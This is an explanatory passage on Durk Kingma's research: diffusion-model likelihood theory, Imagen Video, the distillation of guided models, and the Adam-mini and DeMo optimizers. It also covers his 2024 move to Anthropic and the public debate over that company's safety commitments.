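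Their best FID on CIFAR-10 was 2.20, a record even against models that used the image labels. They reached a record 2.99 bits per dimension among models evaluated the same way, and generated the first convincing 1024 × 1024 images from a model of this type. The two CIFAR-10 records came from different models, and the noising process that produced the best images gave worse likelihoods. The method could fill in missing parts of a picture or colour a black-and-white one without retraining. Sampling was still slower than with GANs.

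### Variational Diffusion Models

Diffusion models made good pictures, but autoregressive models still assigned higher probability to real ones. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, set out to close this gap by training on the ELBO, and found that it has a very simple form. They described each noise level by its signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α²/σ²

For α² = 0.8 and σ² = 0.2, the SNR is 0.8/0.2 = 4. It falls as t rises.

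The ELBO for a diffusion model has a term for how closely the noisiest latent matches the Gaussian prior and a term for how well the cleanest latent determines the exact pixel values. These depend only on the two ends of the process. Everything in between goes into the diffusion loss, which adds up a KL divergence for each denoising step. The true step and the model's step are Gaussians with the same variance, and their means differ only because the model has to use its guess x̂ in place of x. For a step from time t to a less noisy time s, the KL divergence works out as

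½ (SNR(s) − SNR(t)) ||x − x̂||²

Suppose a step raises the SNR from 4 to 9, and the squared error of the guess at SNR 4, summed over all pixels, is 0.02. The step costs ½ × 5 × 0.02 = 0.05 nats. Now split it in two at SNR 6, where the image is cleaner and the error is, say, 0.012. The cost becomes ½ × 2 × 0.02 + ½ × 3 × 0.012 = 0.038 nats. More steps give a better bound as long as the network predicts better from cleaner images, so Kingma and colleagues let the number of steps go to infinity. The sum then becomes an integral, with v standing for the SNR:

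diffusion loss = ½ ∫ E||x − x̂(z, v)||² dv, from the lowest SNR to the highest

Time no longer appears in this formula. A noise schedule sets the SNR at each t, and the SNR can fall quickly at first and slowly later, or the other way round. The loss is the same if the endpoints are the same, just as the area under a curve doesn't depend on how fast one moves along the axis. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the process shrinks the image as it adds noise. An SNR of 4 can come from α² = 0.8 and σ² = 0.2 or from α² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and the two noisy images differ only by a constant factor, which a network can undo. Several models that had looked different were therefore equivalent in continuous time.

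The schedule still matters in practice. Training estimates the integral from randomly chosen noise levels, and the schedule determines how often each level comes up, which affects the variance of the estimate. Kingma and colleagues trained the schedule to reduce this variance. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.53, compared with about 31 for two existing schedules with the same endpoints. The schedule also matters because the result holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 2.65 bits per dimension (lower is better) with 10,000 steps, 2.90 with 100 and 7.54 with 10.

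Kingma and colleagues also gave the network extra inputs, sines and cosines of the pixel values at high frequencies, which turn tiny differences in a pixel into large ones. This was important for the scores because likelihood depends on the exact value of every pixel, even though such small differences matter little to the eye. They also let the model learn the endpoints of the noise schedule, and the learned starting point was much less noisy than in earlier models. With an earlier fixed schedule, the result stayed above 4 bits per dimension even with the extra inputs.

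The model beat the best earlier results, all from autoregressive models, in bits per dimension:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Variational diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3.77 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.43 | 3.40 |

Glow's scores from three years earlier were much worse on all three datasets. The improvement over the autoregressive models was clear on CIFAR-10 and small on ImageNet, though the new scores are upper bounds, so the true values may be slightly better. Training on flipped, rotated and recoloured images improved the CIFAR-10 score to 2.49. The model also trained quickly, passing the old CIFAR-10 record in about a tenth of the time the previous best model had taken. Kingma and colleagues also demonstrated lossless compression with the model, storing CIFAR-10 images in 2.72 bits per value instead of 8, although this required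 hundreds of passes through the network.

The images were less impressive, with an FID of 7.41 on CIFAR-10, far behind the 2.20 that Song and colleagues had reached. Kingma and colleagues improved the FID to 4.0 by switching to the loss that Ho and colleagues had used in 2020, which weights the noise levels differently from the ELBO. The best loss for likelihood therefore seemed to be different from the best loss for image quality.

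### When a weighted loss is still an ELBO

Two years later, Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that they are more closely related than they look. They wrote all the common diffusion losses in one form, using λ = log SNR:

loss = ½ ∫ w(λ) E||ε − ε̂||² dλ

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, and w(λ) is the weight on each noise level. With w = 1 everywhere, this is the diffusion loss from 2021 written in different variables. The other losses differ from it only in w.

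They proved that if the weight never decreases as the noise increases, the loss is equivalent to the ELBO on data with Gaussian noise added, averaged over a range of noise levels. Adding noise to training data is a common form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data.

An example with three noise levels shows where the condition comes from. Let a, b and c be the unweighted losses at low, medium and high noise. The negative ELBO for clean images is a + b + c, up to a constant, because generating one means denoising through all three levels. For slightly noisy images it is b + c, and for very noisy images just c. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the total loss is

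0.2a + 0.5b + c = 0.2(a + b + c) + 0.3(b + c) + 0.5c

This is ordinary ELBO training on a mixture of 20% clean, 30% slightly noisy and 50% very noisy images. If the weights are instead 0.2, 1 and 0.5, so that they rise and then fall, the total is

0.2a + b + 0.5c = 0.2(a + b + c) + 0.8(b + c) − 0.5c

The interpretation fails because of the minus sign, since a mixture cannot contain −50% very noisy images. The paper's proof does the same for a continuous range of noise levels, using integration by parts.

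Four of the eight losses that Kingma and Gao compared meet the condition. These include the ELBO itself and the standard form of flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity from noise to data. The four that do not meet it include the most widely used loss at the time, noise prediction with a "cosine" schedule, which gives the most weight to medium noise.

The theorem explains why weighting the loss can improve images without abandoning likelihood as the training objective. A weighted loss still fits a probability distribution, but it gives more weight to large shapes, which survive the noise, than to fine pixel detail. The theorem also makes it possible to compare diffusion models fairly with other types, since a researcher could train an autoregressive model on the same noisy data with the same objective and see which does better. Kingma and Gao left this experiment to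 others.

They tested whether weights that meet the condition also work well. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, replacing the cosine weighting with one that rises steadily with noise improved FID from 1.85 to 1.68, but another of this kind worsened it to 1.94. At higher resolutions, they changed the weighting and training schedule of a strong existing model and improved FID from 1.91 to 1.75 at 128 × 128, from 2.77 to 2.40 at 256 × 256 and from 3.54 to 2.99 at 512 × 512.

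The condition isn't necessary for good images, however. EDM, a leading method, violates it, and modifying EDM's weighting to satisfy it left the FID at 1.43. The experiments show that researchers can have the ELBO interpretation with little or no loss of image quality, but not that the interpretation itself improves images.

### Imagen Video

*Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google diffusion system that turns a written prompt into a 5.3-second clip of 1280 × 768 pixels at 24 frames per second. Kingma was seventh of eleven authors and not one of the five co-leads. The system uses the continuous-time formulation from *Variational Diffusion Models*, but was trained with a plain noise-prediction loss instead of the ELBO.

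A clip of this size has about 126 million pixels, too many for one model to generate directly. Imagen Video therefore uses seven diffusion models with 11.6 billion parameters in total. T5, a pretrained language model, first converts the prompt into numbers. According to Google Research's *Imagen Video* page, the base model then generates 16 frames of 40 × 24 pixels, at 3 frames per second. Of the other six models, three add frames between existing ones and three enlarge the frames. The final clip has 8,192 times as many pixels as the base model's output.

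Each model generates its whole block of frames at once, which helps keep motion consistent. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, notes that earlier text-to-video systems were modest in resolution and length.

### Fewer sampling steps

The main practical drawback of diffusion models was the number of steps, and guidance doubled the cost. Most text-to-image systems run the network with and without the prompt at each step, then exaggerate the difference:

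guided prediction = (1 + w) × (prediction with prompt) − w × (prediction without prompt)

If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.6 and 0.5, and w = 2, the guided prediction is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. A higher w makes images match the prompt better but reduces their variety.

*On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (Meng, Rombach et al., 2022) describes how to train a faster "student" model to imitate a guided diffusion model. Chenlin Meng led the project, partly during an internship at Google, and Kingma was fourth of seven authors. The student first learns to produce the guided prediction in one pass, with the guidance weight w as an extra input. It then learns to do two sampling steps in one, and the resulting model becomes the teacher for the next round. Eight rounds of halving reduce 1,024 steps to 4. Salimans and Ho had invented the halving procedure earlier that year for models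 without guidance.

On ImageNet at 64 × 64, students with 4 to 16 steps matched a teacher with 1,024 steps, a speed-up of up to 256 times. With a guidance weight of 0.3, a four-step student had an FID of 2.17, compared with 2.36 for the teacher (lower is better). Without guidance, the four-step student had an FID of 4.14, compared with 2.92 for the teacher, and the student needed eight steps to match it. A single step gave clearly worse results in both cases.

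The factor of 256 overstates the practical gain, since other samplers already needed far fewer than 1,024 steps. For Stable Diffusion, which runs on compressed images, Meng and colleagues reported good results in one to four steps, at least ten times faster than existing methods. With four steps, their FID was 26.0, compared with 34.1 for DPM++, a fast sampler that requires no extra training. With eight steps, DPM++ scored slightly better (25.6 compared with 26.9), but it still had to compute two predictions per step.

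Google soon used distillation for video. *Dreamix* (2023), a video editor built on Imagen Video, used 8 sampling steps for its distilled enlarging models and 128 for two that were not distilled.

*EM Distillation for One-step Diffusion Models* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), Kingma's last diffusion paper from his time at Google, trains a student model to turn a noise vector into an image in a single step. Sirui Xie, who had been an intern at Google DeepMind, led the work, and Kingma was the third of nine authors. Many one-step methods penalize the student for making images that are improbable under the teacher model, but hardly penalize it for leaving out whole kinds of image. The paper uses an objective closer to maximum likelihood, which does penalize omissions. After the student generates an image, a short random search adjusts both the noise vector and the image to fit the teacher's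 distribution better, and the student trains towards the adjusted image.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the teacher, this cut the time per image from 2.59 to 0.09 seconds, while FID rose only from 8.78 to 9.66. Quality fell more on ImageNet at 128 × 128, where the teacher was Kingma and Gao's model. There, FID rose from 1.75 to 6.0, and a rival method reached 3.1 with two steps. The student had to start as a copy of the teacher, because training it from scratch did not give competitive results.

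### Google's language models

It is unclear what Kingma's work on text at Google involved. His published papers from these years are mostly about images, video, speech and general theory. As of February 2025, the bibliography dblp listed no report on Gemini or any other language model under his name. This is fairly good evidence that he was not a prominent author of one, but dblp can miss a name in an author list of hundreds. He may also have worked on text models that Google never published.

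### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion and the closely related method of flow matching are now standard for generating images and video. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image use flow matching. Whether such a model satisfies Kingma and Gao's condition depends on how often its developers sample each noise level during training. Distillation is also routine. For example, Black Forest Labs trained the open version of FLUX.2 to produce guided predictions in one pass, as Meng and colleagues had done.

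Much of the research on video diffusion still aims to reduce computation. In *HiStream*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start at low resolution and refine the result, as Imagen Video did, but generate the video in chunks and use fewer denoising steps for the later chunks. Their fastest version ran 107.5 times as fast as the baseline, with somewhat lower quality. Other researchers use diffusion to animate still pictures. *Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2026) cites recent work on rotating 3D characters and on editing video.

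Diffusion is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be slightly noisy in the way a pixel can. Most diffusion language models hide words at random and learn to fill them in. They can write many words at once, while an autoregressive model writes one token at a time. Google DeepMind showed an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, but most language models are still autoregressive. In 2024 Jiaxin Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that some of the theory carries over from images. For models that hide words, the continuous-time ELBO is also a weighted integral and depends on the schedule only through its endpoints.

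## The move to Anthropic in 2024 and what Kingma has said about AI safety

Kingma left Google for Anthropic in October 2024 and announced the move on X on October 1. Capacity's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI co-founder Durk Kingma* (2024) reproduces the main post, in which he wrote that "Anthropic's approach to AI development resonates significantly with my own beliefs" and that he looked forward to "contributing to Anthropic's mission of developing powerful AI systems responsibly". He was also eager to work with the team, which included "great ex-colleagues from OpenAI and Google". In a second post that day, which Maginative reproduced, he said he would work mostly from the Netherlands and visit the San Francisco Bay Area as often as he could.

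In these posts, Kingma did not criticize OpenAI or Google, name any particular risk from AI, say which team he was joining, or use the word "safe" or "safety". Capacity quotes him as wanting to contribute to "responsible and safe development of AI", but that phrase is not in the post, whose only similar word is "responsibly".

The posts suggest that he was in favour of building powerful AI, since someone who thought nobody should build it yet would be unlikely to look forward to helping. But they give little idea of how worried he was, because people with very different estimates of the danger could all say they want to develop AI responsibly. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a longer piece about him by Laurens Verhagen on 6 December 2024, under a headline about his part in the beginnings of OpenAI.

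Kingma had left OpenAI six years before he joined Anthropic, and he came from Google, so his move is almost no evidence about conditions at OpenAI in 2024. Several reporters nevertheless treated it as part of an exodus from OpenAI. Quinn linked it to the recent departure of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and to rumours of a restructuring. Maginative grouped it with two other moves to Anthropic that year, those of John Schulman and of Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI.

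### Schulman and Karpathy

Two other members of OpenAI's founding team have joined Anthropic. Schulman moved in August 2024 and was more specific about his reasons. He wrote on X that he wanted to focus more on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. He added that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. He had left Anthropic by February 2025 and then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati had founded.

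Andrej Karpathy announced his move on 19 May 2026. Axios reported that he would work on pre-training, the huge training runs that give Claude its core knowledge and capabilities, and called the hire a "major coup" in the competition for talent. Karpathy had been running his education company, Eureka Labs, so Schulman was the only one of the three who came directly from OpenAI.

Kingma joined Anthropic mainly because he agreed with the company. His endorsement was broader but vaguer than that of Schulman, whose reasons were about the work he wanted to do.

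### What "Anthropic's approach" meant

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, some of its leading developers should be people who take the dangers seriously. Such a company can study the most capable models directly and set standards that others may follow. An obvious objection is that the company also adds another competitor to the race to build powerful AI.

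Anthropic's main answer to this objection in October 2024 was its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic would have to improve its safeguards against misuse and theft.

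Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training, at least every time "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute reflects both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both is a fourfold increase. If a model's abilities outgrew the safety measures, Anthropic would pause training until the measures caught up.

Two weeks after Kingma's announcement, on 15 October 2024, Anthropic revised the policy. The new version set out more explicitly which abilities would require stronger safeguards, including giving serious help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and carrying out AI research autonomously. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

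In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, which is also when a company will be most tempted to abandon it.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a public statement on 18 November 2026, and the decision was one of the complaints behind it. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) similarly argued that the company's stock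 market flotation and the pace of the technology bring closer the catastrophe Anthropic warns of.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

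Mowshowitz (2026) gives a more mixed verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with taking bold stands, even when they sometimes hurt it substantially, and with a safety culture that he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic could plausibly make AI safe if that mainly takes competence and genuine concern, but that being more careful than its competitors won't be enough if the problem is much harder.

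Kingma's posts don't show where he stands on this question. They also came more than a year before Anthropic dropped the pause commitments, so they cannot count as support for that decision or anything the company has done since.

### Research since the move

On his website, Kingma describes his work at Anthropic as "research on large-scale machine learning", not as safety research. His career profile lists only "ML Research". The conference papers he has published since joining include two on training algorithms, Adam-mini and DeMo. Both algorithms aim to reduce the resources needed to train large models, but the projects began before he joined, so they are better evidence of his interests than of his duties at Anthropic.

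*Adam-mini* (2024), by Yushun Zhang and colleagues, including Kingma, describes a way to reduce the memory that Adam needs. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, m (of the gradient) and v (of its square). For Llama 2-7B, a Meta language model with about 6.74 billion parameters, m and v together take up 53.92 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Adam-mini removes more than 99.9% of the v values, which halves this to 26.96 gigabytes.

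Adam-mini groups the parameters into blocks and uses a single v for each block, the average of the values that Adam would have stored separately. If a block has four parameters with v values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02, Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of its own v, which is 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and about 0.14 respectively. Adam-mini averages the four values to get 0.02 and divides all four steps by the square root of that average, about 0.14.

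This works only if the blocks are well chosen. Zhang and colleagues chose them by studying the Hessian, a matrix that shows how each parameter's gradient changes when another parameter changes. In a small transformer, the type of network used for most language models, they found groups of parameters that interacted strongly with each other and only weakly with the rest. In most layers, each group consists of the weights that feed into one neuron. When they instead used the network's standard parameter groups as blocks, such as a whole weight matrix, the loss sometimes jumped during training.

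Adam-mini performed about as well as AdamW on language models with 39 million to 13 billion parameters. It also worked with AdamW's usual settings, so switching requires little tuning. The researchers tested more systematically how performance changes with size, using about 20 tokens per parameter, but only on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Adam-mini did slightly better than AdamW at every size in that test.

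Adam-mini was also faster when memory was short. On Llama 2-7B with two GPUs, it processed 49.6% more text per second than AdamW, which cut training time by a third. Each GPU could process four examples at once with Adam-mini, but only one with AdamW. Large developers can divide the stored values among many GPUs, so they would probably gain less. The paper also reports that training on 140 billion tokens takes 6,979 GPU-hours instead of 10,438, but these figures are probably projections, because they are almost exactly 140 times those for 1 billion tokens.

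The first version of the paper appeared in June 2024, while Kingma was at Google, and the latest gives his affiliation as Anthropic. A brief statement on wider effects warns that the algorithm could be "a potential threat" if people use the resulting models illegally. Such statements are standard and the paper has many authors, so this is very weak evidence of Kingma's own views on risk.

**DeMo**, short for decoupled momentum, reduces the amount of data that GPUs exchange. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every GPU has a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The GPUs average their gradients at every step so that their copies stay identical. For a large model, they send gigabytes each time, so developers usually put the GPUs in one data centre and link them with expensive high-speed connections.

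Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, had each GPU keep its own momentum, a running total of past gradients, and share only the most important part of it. At each step, a GPU does the following:

1. Multiply the momentum by 0.999 and add the new gradient.
2. Divide the momentum into blocks, for example of 64 × 64 numbers, and rewrite each block as a sum of wave patterns. (JPEG compression uses the same technique, the discrete cosine transform.)
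3. Send the other GPUs only the k strongest patterns in each block, and subtract them from the local momentum.
4. Combine the patterns from all the GPUs and update the model.

With k = 8, a GPU sends 8 patterns for each block of 4,096 numbers. The rest stay in the GPU's momentum, where weak but persistent patterns can build up until they are strong enough to send. Suppose a pattern needs a strength of 1 to be in the top 8, and each new gradient adds 0.2 to it. After six steps its strength is about 1.2, so the GPU sends it.

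Peng and colleagues tested DeMo on a language model with 1.18 billion parameters, training it on 100 billion tokens with 64 GPUs. They used a version that moves every parameter by the same amount and takes only the direction from the combined patterns. This version doesn't need v, so it also uses less memory than AdamW. The table shows the results for blocks of 64 × 64. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

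| Method | Data sent per GPU per step | Final loss (lower is better) | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | 2.73 | 0.43 |
| DeMo, k = 32 | 110.3 MB | 2.63 | 0.48 |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 27.6 MB | 2.64 | 0.47 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 2.71 | 0.44 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 2.76 | 0.41 |

With k = 2, DeMo sent about 350 times less data than AdamW and still reached a slightly lower loss. With k = 1, it did worse. The reduction in data is more convincing than the lower loss, which may be partly due to the researchers running AdamW with its suggested default settings instead of tuning it. Weak baselines have made other new optimizers look better than they are.

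The design also relies on three conjectures about how momentum behaves, for example that a few patterns contain most of the fast-changing part. Peng and colleagues had no proofs of these, and wrote that "a large leap of faith was needed". In *DeMo*, a later version of the paper with three more authors, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) present the method as a drop-in replacement for any optimizer that uses momentum. They say it maintains convergence, whereas Peng and colleagues claimed in 2024 that it improved convergence.

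Kingma says in a footnote to the 2024 paper that he did the work "in the author's personal capacity as an independent researcher before joining Anthropic". His two co-authors were at Nous Research, a company that develops open models.

DeMo could matter for AI policy as well as for cost. Some proposals for regulating AI depend on the fact that training the most capable models takes large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Such regulation would be harder to enforce if developers could train these models on GPUs scattered across many sites with ordinary internet connections. The 2024 paper mentions that GPUs might no longer need to be in one place, but only as a practical advantage. Its experiments are far from showing that this is possible for the most capable models, since the leading open models are hundreds of times larger than the one tested.
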